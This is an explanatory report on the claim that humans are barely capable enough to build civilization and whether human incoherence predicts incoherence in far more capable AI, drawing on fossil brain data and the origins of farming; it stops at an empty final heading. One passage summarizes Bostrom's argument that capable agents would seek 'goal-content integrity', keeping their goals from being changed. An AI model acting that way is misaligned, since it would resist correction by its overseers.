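# Humans as the least capable species able to build civilization, and what this means for extrapolation

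## What the claim says and what it is used to argue

The threshold claim is that humans have little more than the minimum ability a species needs to build a technological civilization. Ability here means whatever mix of mental and social capacities it takes to develop farming, cities, writing and science. The term leaves open how much of that mix is raw intelligence. Because humans were the first species on Earth to build such a civilization, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that humans probably have little more ability than the task required, and that human habits of mind are therefore a poor guide to much more capable minds.

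The claim matters mostly as a reply to an inference from human behaviour. The inference is that humans, the most capable minds anyone knows of, are inconsistent, so AI systems more capable than humans may well be inconsistent too. Humans want conflicting things, abandon plans halfway and sabotage their own projects. Some machine-learning researchers go further and expect inconsistency to grow with intelligence. This matters in practice because a familiar fear about advanced AI is that a system will pursue the wrong goal steadily and skilfully. A system with no steady goal could still do harm, but more as faulty machinery does.

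People who give the threshold reply grant that humans are inconsistent but deny that humans are a fair sample of capable minds. They argue that humans are the most capable species only because no better one has appeared yet, and that a mind barely able to run a civilization will probably run it badly.

The dispute is about whether human inconsistency is more like the pitching of early aircraft or more like drag. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 was the best powered aeroplane in the world, but it was very hard to keep level. The pitching came from faults of an early design, so it would have been wrong to conclude that all later and faster aeroplanes would pitch about as badly. Drag, by contrast, affects every aeroplane and grows with speed.

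### Where the claim comes from

The version that ties the claim to inconsistency is older than the famous one. A user of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk, had asked why otherwise smart people spend their time on semi-productive things when much better options are available. The user's example was a man who wants only to be a great comedian and watches re-runs of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends* to achieve this. Salamon (2010) replied in *Humans are not automatically strategic* with the example of an eight-year-old who fails a calculus test. The failure can be explained without a "fear of success", because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones.

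She argues that most courses of action are likewise useless for any given goal, and that neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard towards the few that work. She lists eight things that would help people reach their goals but that they don't do automatically: ask what they are trying to achieve, ask how they could tell whether they had achieved it, become curious about information that would help, gather it, test unfamiliar methods, put most of their effort into the methods that work best, make sure they really want the goal, and arrange their surroundings so that they keep at it. Her most basic explanation for why people don't do these things is that humans are "only just on the cusp of general intelligence".

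She does not argue for that phrase. The only number near it is her guess that perhaps 5% of people have enough abstract reasoning skill to see the use of the eight habits once someone points them out. The guess helps show what she means by a cusp, because she draws the line within the human species. A few people can follow the reasoning, but hardly anyone acts on it unprompted because, she thinks, abstract reasoning has little influence on the systems that drive behaviour. Her threshold is also general intelligence, whereas later writers refer to civilization.

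A second version appeared on the same forum two years later. *How minimal is our intelligence?* (2012) credits it to Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher. The argument is that if civilization had been possible at a lower level of intelligence, people would now face the same problems with less intelligence. On this view, it is unsurprising that the builders of a civilization find its problems hard, since a species that found them easy would probably have built a civilization sooner. The post then disputes this, arguing that climate and diet had more to do with when civilization began. Like Salamon, Branwen uses the threshold to explain why humans do badly at something. But he is explaining why problems are hard, and a mind can find a problem hard while consistently wanting it solved.

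Many people connect the claim with an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI, he defends a scale of cognitive performance on which all humans, from the "village idiot" to Einstein, fall within a very narrow band. If the band is narrow and the average human is near the minimum needed to build civilization, then Einstein is near it too, which extends the threshold claim to the most capable humans. The idea cannot establish the claim, though, since a narrow band could lie anywhere on the scale. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the course of hominid evolution as one of several kinds of evidence about an "intelligence explosion", a process in which AI improves AI at a growing pace. This evidence concerns how fast ability would rise, which does not determine how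 consistent that ability would be.

The best-known wording of the claim is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they fill that niche because they reached it first, not because they are specially suited to it. Quote collections disagree about the source. *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, a web collection, attributes the sentence to his book *Superintelligence*. Another collection cites Bostrom's *Science AMA series* (2014), a question-and-answer session on Reddit, but adds a page number, 53, which a Reddit thread doesn't have. The number looks doubtful even for the book, because page 53 falls in a chapter on the forms that superintelligence might take, according to *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to *Superintelligence*. The sentence would fit better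 a few pages earlier, where Bostrom discusses genetic methods that might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

### What Bostrom does with it

Bostrom uses the sentence to argue that a mind could be much more capable than a human one. He makes the same point when he writes that there is "no reason to suppose Homo sapiens to have reached the apex" of biological cognition. Brundage (2015) reads him this way in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book. He places the "dumbest animals" idea next to Yudkowsky's scale and the advantages of digital hardware, then turns to how quickly machines might surpass people. He does not discuss there whether those machines would be more consistent than people.

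Salamon and Bostrom use nearly the same premise for different purposes. Salamon uses it to explain why humans perform poorly, while Bostrom infers from it that capability can go far above the human level. Someone can accept either inference and reject the other.

Bostrom's inference also has a gap. Even if humans are near the minimum intelligence needed for civilization, that minimum might also be close to the maximum possible, in which case nothing could stand far above them. Technically Exists (2018), a personal blog, states the missing step explicitly. It first argues that whatever intelligence people find themselves with inside a civilization must be roughly the least that could have produced it. It then adds that this minimum seems unlikely to also be the most that the laws of physics allow. The second step is a reasonable judgment of plausibility, but it does not follow from the first.

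A stronger argument for headroom above human ability doesn't depend on the threshold claim, so it would hold even if humans had far more ability than civilization requires. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) starts from limits on the human brain's cell count, energy supply, internal communication speed, memory, component reliability, and input and output bandwidth. Other possible brains and machines would escape some or all of these limits. Carlsmith adds that cognitive ability already varies a good deal among people and between species, and that artificial systems have matched or beaten people at particular tasks such as calculation, games and image recognition.

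Not everyone accepts that there is headroom above human intelligence. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that AI research could run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. That might explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than people, are not superintelligent. Computers would then end up about as smart as humans, with quicker access to more knowledge. Bengio offered this as a guess and said that nobody knew enough to do better. If no mind can be far more capable than a human, the argument about consistency has no minds to apply to.

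### Three senses of coherence

This report has so far used the word "consistent", but the usual term in this debate is "coherence", meaning the degree to which behaviour fits one stable, consistent set of goals. The definition covers at least three things, and a mind can do well on one and badly on another.

One is consistency among choices. Suppose a woman looking for a flat prefers the cheap one to the central one, the central one to the big one, and the big one to the cheap one. No way of scoring the flats fits these choices, because the cheap flat would have to score higher than itself. This is called a preference cycle, and it can cost her money. If she has the cheap flat and will pay £10 for any swap to a flat she likes better, she will swap cheap for big, big for central, and central for cheap. She will then have paid £30 to end up with the flat she started with.

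Another is stability over time. A man can choose consistently on any given day and still want something else a month later. Salamon mentions in passing the temptations that come from hyperbolic discounting, which is a pattern of this kind. In its simplest form, a reward of size *A* that arrives after *D* days has a present value of

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *k* measures impatience. Take *k* = 0.2 and a choice between £100 and, a day later, £110. When the £100 is 30 days off, the two options are worth about 14.3 and 15.3, and the man plans to wait for the larger sum. On the day itself they are worth 100 and about 91.7, and he takes the smaller one. Nothing has changed except the date. Under exponential discounting, where *V* = *A* × *d*^*D* for some fixed *d* below 1, the second option is worth 1.1*d* times the first at any distance, so the ranking never flips. A change of mind is not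 always incoherence in this sense. A smoker who quits after reading about lung cancer has learned something, whereas the man with the £100 has learned nothing between his plan and his choice.

The remaining sense, and the one Salamon mostly writes about, is whether people's actions serve the goals they profess. She gives everyday examples. People go through long training programmes "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. People who type for hours every day stay two-finger typists. Even numerate people take precautions against illness and car accidents without looking up which risks are larger. The trainee in the first example may want money consistently and for life, but that desire doesn't guide what they do.

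This last sense is hard to separate from plain ability. Someone who never checks the salary figures looks a lot like someone who is not very good at getting rich. If "more capable" means better at achieving goals, then more capable minds will score better here almost by definition, and the threshold claim adds nothing. Coherence in the other two senses clearly doesn't depend on ability, because a thermostat has almost none, yet it never has cyclical preferences and never drifts from its setting.

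Salamon's cases can also be read differently. The would-be comedian may just like cartoons, and "becoming a comedian" may be a story he tells about himself. Salamon allows for this when she writes that people have goals only in some limited senses: they tell stories about aiming at something, look for activities that suit the role, and sometimes feel glad or disappointed at the result. On this reading, the mismatch is between what people claim to want and what they actually want, and it is much less obvious that more ability would remove it.

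### The argument and its two conclusions

With those distinctions in hand, the argument from the threshold claim to AI comes out as three premises:

1. Humans are near the minimum of civilization-building ability.
2. Human incoherence is largely due to their being near that minimum.
3. Minds far above the minimum would lack that cause of incoherence, and would gain no new cause of equal strength.

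Bostrom asserts the first. Salamon asserts something close to the first two, though her minimum is for general intelligence, and by incoherence she mainly means a failure to serve professed goals.

"Near" in the first premise has two possible meanings, and the difference matters for the second premise. A species might count as near the minimum because its overshoot (how far above the minimum it stands when its civilization appears) is small compared with the headroom above it. Or it might count as near because it has almost no slack, so that running a civilization strains it. With enough headroom, a species could be near in the first sense and still have plenty of slack. Only the second sense gives a reason to expect malfunctions. Bostrom needs only the first for his purpose, so someone can agree with his sentence without accepting the second premise.

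Premise 2 can also fail on its own. If people are inconsistent because, for example, evolution gave them competing drives, then being the least capable species able to build civilization would explain very little of their inconsistency.

Premise 3 is partly true almost by definition, since minds far above the minimum lack whatever trouble comes from being near it. But it also requires that they not pick up new troubles, and whether they would depends on how minds work. A larger mind might have more parts to coordinate or more aims to reconcile. *Superintelligence* offers a consideration on the other side. In Brundage's summary, Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would tend to share certain sub-goals, including "goal-content integrity", keeping their present goals from changing. An agent that wanted this and could bring it about would be coherent in the sense of being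 stable over time. But this argument concerns what goal-directed agents have reason to do, and it doesn't depend on where humans fall on any scale. It also starts from an agent that already has final goals, which is part of what someone worried about incoherence would dispute.

People use the claim to argue for two conclusions, and they conflate them. The weak conclusion is that human incoherence is not good evidence that far more capable minds will be incoherent. The strong conclusion is that far more capable minds will be more coherent than humans. Both need premises 1 and 2 and the easy half of premise 3, and the strong conclusion also needs the hard half.

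Suppose Ana is 50% confident that far more capable minds will be incoherent. She thinks there was a 90% chance that humans would turn out incoherent if those minds will be, and a 30% chance if they won't be. Human incoherence is then three times as likely if far more capable minds will be incoherent as it is if they won't be, so seeing it should raise her confidence to 75%.

Suppose she now accepts premises 1 and 2. Minds near the minimum would then be incoherent whatever happens higher up, so she has to raise the 30%, say to 80%, which makes her confidence about 53%. If she is only half persuaded, she might use 55%, midway between the two, which makes her confidence about 62%. The weak conclusion therefore comes in degrees, and a person can accept much of it while doubting both premises.

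Ana cannot use this reasoning to get below 50%, because explaining away a piece of evidence only returns her to the estimate she had before seeing it. To reach the strong conclusion, she would need a positive reason to think that coherence rises with ability, and the threshold claim does not provide one. The weak conclusion also applies only to evidence from humans. If measurements showed that AI systems become less coherent as they become more capable, Ana could accept everything Salamon and Bostrom wrote about the threshold and still expect very capable machines to be incoherent.

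## Why the first species to build a civilization should be close to the minimum

The usual argument for premise 1, that humans are near the minimum ability needed to build a civilization, is about timing. If a girl tries every morning to reach a biscuit tin on a high shelf, she will be barely tall enough on the morning she first gets it down, because if she were much taller than necessary, she would have reached it weeks earlier.

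Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* makes the same argument about species. It estimates that evolution took about 50 million years to get from rat-like brains to chimpanzee-like ones, but only about 5 million more to reach human brains. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, too recently for evolution to have added much ability since. So ability was still rising slowly when some population first had enough for civilization, civilization followed quickly, and people today have roughly the same brains as the people who started it. If less ability had been enough, civilization would have begun earlier, among less capable people.

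The argument holds only if ability rises slowly, civilization follows soon after a species passes the minimum, and culture then changes much faster than genes. The third condition is the easiest to support. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives the standard formulas for a new mutation whose carriers have a reproductive advantage *s* in a population of *N*. The mutation has about a 2*s* chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations if it happens. For a 3% advantage in a population of 10,000, that is a 6% chance and about 600 generations, or about 15,000 years at 25 years per generation, which is longer than farming has existed.

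### Putting a number on overshoot

The girl would have height to spare if she had spent the past year at her grandmother's, or if she had just put on thick-soled shoes. A species can overshoot in the same two ways:

overshoot ≤ *rT* + *j*

Just before the evolutionary step that carried it over the minimum, the species was below the minimum, so just after that step it can be at most *j* above, where *j* is the size of the step. If it then takes time *T* to build a civilization, and its ability rises at an average rate *r* during that time, it gains another *rT*. *T* could be long if the climate is bad or there is a lack of plants worth farming.

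Brain volume can illustrate how far above the minimum humans might be. It is a poor measure of ability, but it is the best-recorded candidate because researchers can measure it from the inside of fossil skulls. Brains grew by roughly 900 cm³ over the past 3 million years, or 0.3 cm³ per thousand years. If people passed the minimum just as farming began and have gained at that rate ever since, they now have about 4 cm³ more than they need. If the earliest *Homo sapiens* already had enough ability, and something else delayed civilization for 300,000 years, the surplus is about 90 cm³.

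These inputs are roughly right. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives an average endocranial volume of 446 cm³ for *Australopithecus afarensis*, an African relative of humans that lived between about 3.9 and 3.0 million years ago. Its figure for living people is 1,330 cm³, a difference of 884 cm³. *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence* dates the oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, from Morocco, to about 315,000 years ago. For variation between people, *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) uses old measurements of 906 brains, with a standard deviation of about 124 cm³.

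A surplus of 4 cm³ is therefore 0.03 standard deviations, too small to notice. A surplus of 90 cm³ is 0.7 standard deviations, so if brain volumes follow a bell curve, a person exactly at the minimum would have a bigger brain than almost a quarter of people alive today.

The growth rate is the weakest input. Gingerich pooled 14 earlier studies, covering 233 fossils, and fitted growth as a percentage, so that larger brains gain more volume in the same time. He also found that brains grew in two periods, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Brain size hardly changed before the first period or between the two. If the whole 900 cm³ increase happened in those two periods, brains grew during them at two and a half times the average rate.

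| How brains grew | Gain per thousand years | Gain in 12,000 years | Gain in 300,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the same volume each year | 0.3 cm³ | 4 cm³ (0.03 SD) | 90 cm³ (0.7 SD) |
| By the same percentage each year | 0.6 cm³ at today's size | 7 cm³ (0.06 SD) | 166 cm³ (1.3 SD) |
| Only in the two growth periods | 0.75 cm³ | 9 cm³ (0.07 SD) | 225 cm³ (1.8 SD) |

The choice of rate matters a lot, but only if the delay was long. A surplus of 225 cm³ would put about 96% of living people above the minimum, and it is about a quarter of the difference between average chimpanzee and human brain volumes. The threshold claim therefore depends heavily on how long the delay was.

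The actual gain may have been smaller than the bottom row suggests, because *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* reports that the Moroccan skulls already held brains within today's range of volumes. But that range is wide, and the skulls are longer and less rounded than modern ones, so the brain's shape, and possibly the way it worked, kept changing after its volume reached modern levels.

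### When brains shrink

Fossils show no growth in brain size over the past 12,000 years, and perhaps a decline. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decline at 100 to 150 cm³, about one standard deviation. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, tried to date and explain it. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, reanalysed their dataset and disputed the result. According to the UNLV press release *No, human brain did not shrink 3000 years ago*, only 23 of the 987 skulls came from the relevant period, and more than half came from the last 100 years. In Liverpool John Moores University's *Study dismisses hypothesized reduction in modern human brain size*, the critics also say they found no reduction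 at any time since our species began.

If brain volume really has declined, it conflicts with the timing argument. Tattersall and colleagues give an average of 1,499 cm³ for Ice Age *Homo sapiens*, against 1,330 today. People today can run a civilization, so on this measure the minimum is no higher than 1,330. The people who lived just before farming would then have been about 170 cm³ above it. At a growth rate of 0.3 cm³ per thousand years, that surplus would take well over 500,000 years to build up. The minimum may have been passed long before farming, 170 cm³ of brain may make little difference to ability, or starting a civilization may take more ability than keeping one going. The second explanation seems the most likely, especially since Tattersall and colleagues find no growth in brain size around the invention of stone tools, which they consider perhaps the most important mental advance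 in the human record.

The bound still holds, but *r* and *j* now have to be expressed in units of ability, which nobody can measure from a fossil.

### Recent does not mean close

The bound guarantees a small overshoot for a short *T* only if *r* and *j* are also small. Supporters of the threshold claim sometimes leave out this condition and conclude that humans are barely above the minimum just because humans passed it very recently in evolutionary terms.

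Gingerich's rates show how much *r* can vary. Over 3 million years, brain size rose by about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. From one generation to the next, he estimates that it typically changed by about 0.15, over a thousand times as much, which is also about what biologists see in living species. These fast changes mostly cancelled out, so the long-run average measures net change, not the fastest rate possible. The 12,000 years since farming began are about 480 generations, so a gain of one standard deviation in that time would need only 0.002 per generation, about 20 times the long-run rate but a small fraction of the short-run one. Selection can do this without waiting for new mutations, because it can act on many existing gene variants at once.

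Yudkowsky mentions an estimate that the rate of human genetic change rose as much as a hundredfold after farming began. He thinks much of this change involved traits such as the ability to digest milk and wheat, or skin colour at different latitudes, but he leaves some room for changes in intelligence. The period since then was probably too short for evolution to have done very much, though the evidence doesn't rule out some effect.

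Researchers also disagree about whether the growth was smooth. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 fossil skulls, allowing for body size and evolutionary relationships, and found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species. Tattersall and colleagues read the record as irregular and episodic. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views, because a weak but persistent pressure looks like noise over short periods and like a trend over long ones. Acceleration weakens the timing argument, because it means that *r* was highest just when humans were approaching the minimum.

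The argument from Technically Exists has some internal tension. Technically Exists stresses how little time and rebuilding it took to get from an ape's brain to a human one, but the less evolution needed to change to produce a large gain in ability, the larger the overshoot that even a modest delay allows. If ability rose evenly over the 5 million years, a delay of 300,000 years would add 6% of the difference between apes and humans. If Yudkowsky is right that everyone from the village idiot to Einstein falls within a very narrow band, that 6% might be as wide as the band.

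The last step, *j*, could also be large. Yudkowsky argues that we should expect small genetic steps because a gene that helps only in the presence of another gene can't spread until the other is common. Evolution therefore assembles complicated organs slowly and in order. But a small genetic step can still have a large effect. Tattersall and colleagues think modern thought arrived when people invented language, using brains that had evolved for other reasons. If they are right, the capacity for modern thought went unused for some time. This raises the limit on overshoot, whether we count the first use of that capacity as a large step or the unused years as part of the delay.

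The timing argument also assumes that ability has a single scale. Suppose building a civilization requires a score of 10 in both toolmaking and teaching. A species might reach 10 in toolmaking early and be at 40 by the time its teaching reaches 10 and its civilization begins. The timing argument therefore limits overshoot only for the ability that reaches its threshold last.

### The average person or the best inventor

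It is also unclear whose ability has to reach the minimum. Most people have never invented anything that a civilization depends on, and only learned what others had worked out. Yudkowsky points out that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, and that some probably never could, yet they live in a society that uses it constantly.

Suppose a civilization needs only one person in a thousand to be capable of some key invention. On a bell curve, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above average, so the species reaches the minimum while its average member is still that far below the ability the invention requires. Almost everybody would still fall below that level after the small gains in the table. The average person needs only enough ability to copy the inventor, which may be much less.

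Population size also matters. In a connected population of a million, the best person is about 4.8 standard deviations above average, which is about 1.7 more than the best person in a population of a thousand. At the steady rate of 0.3 cm³ per thousand years, evolution would need almost 700,000 years to raise the average by that much. A growing population could therefore have reached the minimum for civilization without any genetic change, and then kept growing. The average human could then be close to the minimum even though the most able people alive are well above it.

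If the minimum applies to rare inventors, then ordinary people's muddled thinking is weak evidence of what a mind that barely meets it is like. To learn that, one would have to look at the inventors.

### Yudkowsky on growing brains

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is more relevant to intelligence above the minimum than to the minimum itself. He uses the growth of the human brain to investigate whether extra thinking ability brings diminishing returns.

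The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink, since the body can use the energy elsewhere. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky compares this to the Jevons paradox in economics, in which cheaper lighting leads people to use so much more of it that their total spending on lighting rises. He concludes that as brains became better designed, adding more brain became more worthwhile. In *New report*, his summary of the paper, he warns against treating the growth as a direct measure of how much intelligence a bigger brain adds.

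The argument is a good reason to doubt that the benefits of intelligence ran out well before the human level. It is less informative about the human level itself, because brains have stopped growing and Yudkowsky himself allows that the benefits may have levelled off recently.

He adds that if each improvement had been harder to get than the last, other species should have had time to nearly catch up, whereas chimpanzees don't have even a primitive language. But chimpanzees may be the wrong species to look at, because until a few tens of thousands of years ago humans had competitors who had nearly caught up, at least in brain size. Tattersall and colleagues count at least three separate lineages of the genus *Homo* in which brains grew larger at about the same time. One of them led to the Neanderthals, whose brains averaged 1,415 cm³.

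Yudkowsky comes closest to the threshold claim when he discusses one-time gains, such as the ability to pass knowledge on. One could argue that this gain explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees and can't be repeated. He agrees that humans have crossed thresholds of this kind, but he doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way over one "rather than 10% or 0.03%". People still pass on knowledge slowly and badly, through speech and years of schooling, and a mind that could copy skills directly would do much better. He also raises the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little might bring most of the benefit, in which case perfect sharing would add much less.

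### Is there a ceiling just above?

Humans could be near the minimum and still have hardly any headroom, which is the gap in Bostrom's inference.

One argument for a ceiling on intelligence is that large brains use a lot of energy and large heads make birth dangerous. These drawbacks may explain why brains stopped growing, though Yudkowsky doubts that head size is close to its limit, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. Either way, evolution stops enlarging brains when a larger brain no longer leads to more surviving children, which can happen long before extra size stops adding ability. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who was reputed to be the cleverest man of his time but had only one child.

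In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, a 2024 article in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, James Miles argues that there is a limit to how intelligent evolved minds can be. Once a species has language and shared ideas, it lives in large groups held together by culture. Miles thinks that natural selection then stops making the species smarter. He concludes that intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of about 100, however old their civilization or advanced their technology.

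This ceiling is a stronger form of the timing argument. The reasoning is that evolved minds stop near the minimum because culture begins there, so it implies nothing about minds that people build or deliberately alter. Miles's argument also requires culture to stop selection for higher intelligence, which is doubtful. Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew faster in the later species, which they say fits theories in which brains and culture promoted each other's growth. Miles himself thinks human intelligence came from a sudden break with what other primates have. If so, the last step was large, and humans could be far above the minimum. His aliens could be too, by a different amount.

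A more abstract argument for a ceiling is that general intelligence is all or nothing. Yudkowsky's example is Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, in which any mind at the human level can think anything thinkable. The idea comes from computing, where even a simple computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that a person with endless paper and patience could work through a simulation of von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra. He concedes that every future technology people can imagine seems within human understanding, but this is weak evidence, since people can't list the technologies they are unable to imagine.

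The reply from physical limits is stronger. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so a person can take at most about 100 steps in a row in that time. By Yudkowsky's estimate, an ordinary processor of 2013 could run about 10¹⁴ steps in a row in a day, or roughly a billion a second. More steps don't by themselves make a mind cleverer, and a fast machine may still have to wait for a slow experiment. But the limit of 100 steps comes from how neurons work, and it would be a strange coincidence if no mind could do more than neurons can at that speed.

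Differences between people also suggest room for improvement, even in brains made of neurons. Von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person without a brain twice the size. Yudkowsky notes that brain size correlates only modestly with IQ, at about 0.3, and part of that correlation may come from factors such as childhood nutrition. So other differences between brains must matter a great deal, and some of them are genetic.

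Suppose 1,000 gene variants each add the same small amount to ability, and each person has a 50% chance of carrying each one. The average person carries 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. Someone who carried all 1,000 would be more than 30 standard deviations above average, and nobody like that has ever lived. Real variants would not add up so neatly, and some that help a person think might harm their health, so the figure of 30 is only illustrative. But if a whole population's average rose by even a tenth of that, or 3 standard deviations, the typical person would be about as able as the top one in a thousand today.

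## Whether ability or circumstances set the date of civilization

The timing argument works only if civilization followed soon after people became capable of it. Critics reply that people had the ability long before they farmed, but lacked a steady climate, suitable plants and enough neighbours. If they are right, the late start of civilization doesn't show that people were only barely capable of it.

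*How minimal is our intelligence?* makes this objection to the threshold claim by arguing that Ur, an early city in what is now southern Iraq, could arise without anyone having to become cleverer. A city needs food that people can grow in quantity every year and keep through a famine, which means grain. According to the post, farmers in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of river land in the Near East, had a wider variety of grains than anyone else. They also had a short rainy season and a long dry one, which suits grain, and from about 12,000 years ago they had a stable climate. Storage then improved gradually, from crude stone pits in 9500 BCE to buildings that by 6000 BCE could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years.

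But the Earth was also warm from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, and no cities appeared then. The post's author allows that people might have become more intelligent between the two warm periods, but sees no need to assume it, because a change in diet could explain the difference.

### The diet gene and the crowded hunters

The brain needs a fatty acid called DHA. According to the post, people at first relied on fish from the lakes and rivers of central Africa for DHA, until a new gene, about 80,000 years ago, let them make it from other foods. They could not cross the dry north of Africa and reach the Fertile Crescent before then.

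The claim probably comes from real research on the *FADS* genes, which affect how well the body turns plant fats into DHA and similar fats. *Adaptive Evolution of the FADS Gene Cluster within Africa* presents evidence that natural selection favoured efficient versions of these genes about 85,000 years ago. It suggests that they helped people spread across Africa after a period of depending on seafood. But these versions only improved an ability that people already had, and they weren't new. *Evolution of Hominin Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Metabolism* traces the efficient type back about 688,000 years, well before the oldest known *Homo sapiens*.

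The same study confirms that Native American ancestry carries almost only the less efficient type. Mathieson (2020), in *Limited Evidence for Selection at the FADS Locus in Native American Populations*, thinks that Native Americans kept the ancestral version. Yet they domesticated maize, squash and sunflowers, so a missing diet gene can't be what held civilization back. In Europe, according to *The role of Beringia in human adaptation to Arctic conditions*, the efficient type rose from under 10% of gene copies 10,000 years ago to 60–75% today, so most of the increase came after farming had begun. The oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils come from Morocco, across the Sahara from the lakes of central Africa.

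Some of the post's population figures are wrong too. It gives hunter-gatherers a density of one person per acre, or about 247 per square kilometre. Archaeologists who model such populations treat one per square kilometre as very optimistic. The post also puts 65,000 people on 54 acres at Ur, or about 300,000 per square kilometre, which is several times the density of the most crowded cities today. Correcting the first figure strengthens the post's argument, because a sparser population makes it more plausible that people were too scattered to build a civilization.

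### Why nobody farmed in the ice age

The rest of the post's argument, about climate and plants, doesn't depend on the gene. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) make that argument in much more detail in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, arguing that farming was impossible during the last ice age, which ended about 11,600 years ago. Layers of old ice in Greenland show sharp swings in temperature during that period, some lasting only a decade or two. Off the coast of California, the sea warmed and cooled by about 8°C during the ice age, compared with about 2°C since. Much of the world was also dry. The air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 250 when the ice age ended, so plants grew less.

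Even now, bad weather destroys about 10% of a country's crops. Richerson and colleagues think floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Stored grain can get a village through a winter, but it helps much less in a run of bad years. Hunter-gatherers could eat whatever had done well that season, but a farmer who had planted only barley could not.

The argument depends on how fast people can develop farming. In the Near East, one of the quickest cases, the change from hunting and gathering to farming villages took about 4,000 years. People had to work out a balanced diet from plants that are often toxic and low in protein, and then rearrange their work and customs around it. In the ice age, the climate would have changed sharply again long before they finished. But people with fully modern behaviour lived through about 30,000 years of the ice age, so slow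 invention alone doesn't explain why they made so little progress.

The history of the Natufians, who lived at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, is close to a natural experiment. In a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago, they settled in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley. When the cold returned for roughly a thousand years, they went back to moving from place to place. After the cold ended, their successors began to domesticate the same plants. Ability can hardly have fallen and recovered that quickly, so climate almost certainly caused the interruption.

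People may have been able to farm earlier but not wanted to. *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, which links the invention of farming to seasonality, notes that people consumed less per head once they took it up. A capable band with plenty of game therefore had good reason not to farm. Richerson and colleagues doubt that people could have held out for long in a stable climate, because farmland feeds more people than hunting grounds do, and farmers tend to displace their neighbours.

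It is also possible that archaeologists have missed earlier farming. A commenter on the 2012 post points out that conquerors often destroy their rivals' records, so the first city we know of may only be the first whose owners defeated their rivals. The post's author replies that a city occupied for a thousand years leaves remains that are hard to destroy. This reply is stronger for farming because farmers spread, so a single lasting success on any large landmass should have left remains that archaeologists would have found by now.

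### Many beginnings at about the same time

Richerson and colleagues list seven fairly well understood places where people started farming independently: the Near East, northern China, southern China, sub-Saharan Africa, the Andes, Mexico and the eastern United States. They also list two doubtful ones, New Guinea and Amazonia. The evidence for independence is that each of the seven began with different crops and had no farming neighbours. People in eastern North America, for example, were growing sunflowers and a local squash about 4,000 years before Mexican maize reached them.

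Farming began in the Near East soon after the ice age ended, and in China perhaps within a thousand years of that. People in Mexico were growing squash by about 10,000 years ago, and people in eastern North America started farming about 6,000 years ago. These starting dates span less than 6,000 years, although some of these peoples had been separated for far longer.

If ability had set these dates, each population would have had to evolve the missing ability separately and finish at almost the same time as the others. Suppose five populations had been apart for 60,000 years, and each was equally likely to start farming at any point in that time. The chance that all five would start within the last 12,000 years is (1/5)⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The real odds were better, because some of the populations had separated more recently and because techniques build up over time, but it would still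 be a strange coincidence.

The coincidence could be explained if the populations inherited the ability from common ancestors, or if something outside them all, such as the end of the ice age, set the date. These explanations are complementary. Inherited ability explains why people on several continents could farm, but not why they all waited so long. The change in climate explains the wait. A supporter of the threshold claim could answer that the stable climate itself caused people everywhere to evolve greater ability. But evolution would then have had only about a thousand years to do this in the Near East and China, and the climate would still have set the date.

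The ice age ended for everyone at about the same time, so its end doesn't explain why some people started farming thousands of years after others. Local conditions may explain it. Cosmos' *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger* reports on a modelling study which found that, in every known centre, improving conditions favoured denser local populations around the time people domesticated plants or animals. The model can't be used to tell whether farming began in comfortable settled communities or in groups on their fringes.

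All this lengthens the delay between ability and civilization, but perhaps not by much. If New Guinea is a genuine centre, and people reached it about 50,000 years ago, then the ability is probably at least that old and the delay was about 40,000 years. At the average rate of brain growth in the fossil record, 40,000 years adds 12 cm³, or a tenth of a standard deviation. At the fastest rate the fossils suggest, it adds about a quarter of a standard deviation. A supporter of the threshold claim could therefore accept the whole argument about the ice age and still say that humans are barely above the minimum. The delay would seriously weaken the claim only if it reached back to the warm period before the ice age.

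### The last interglacial

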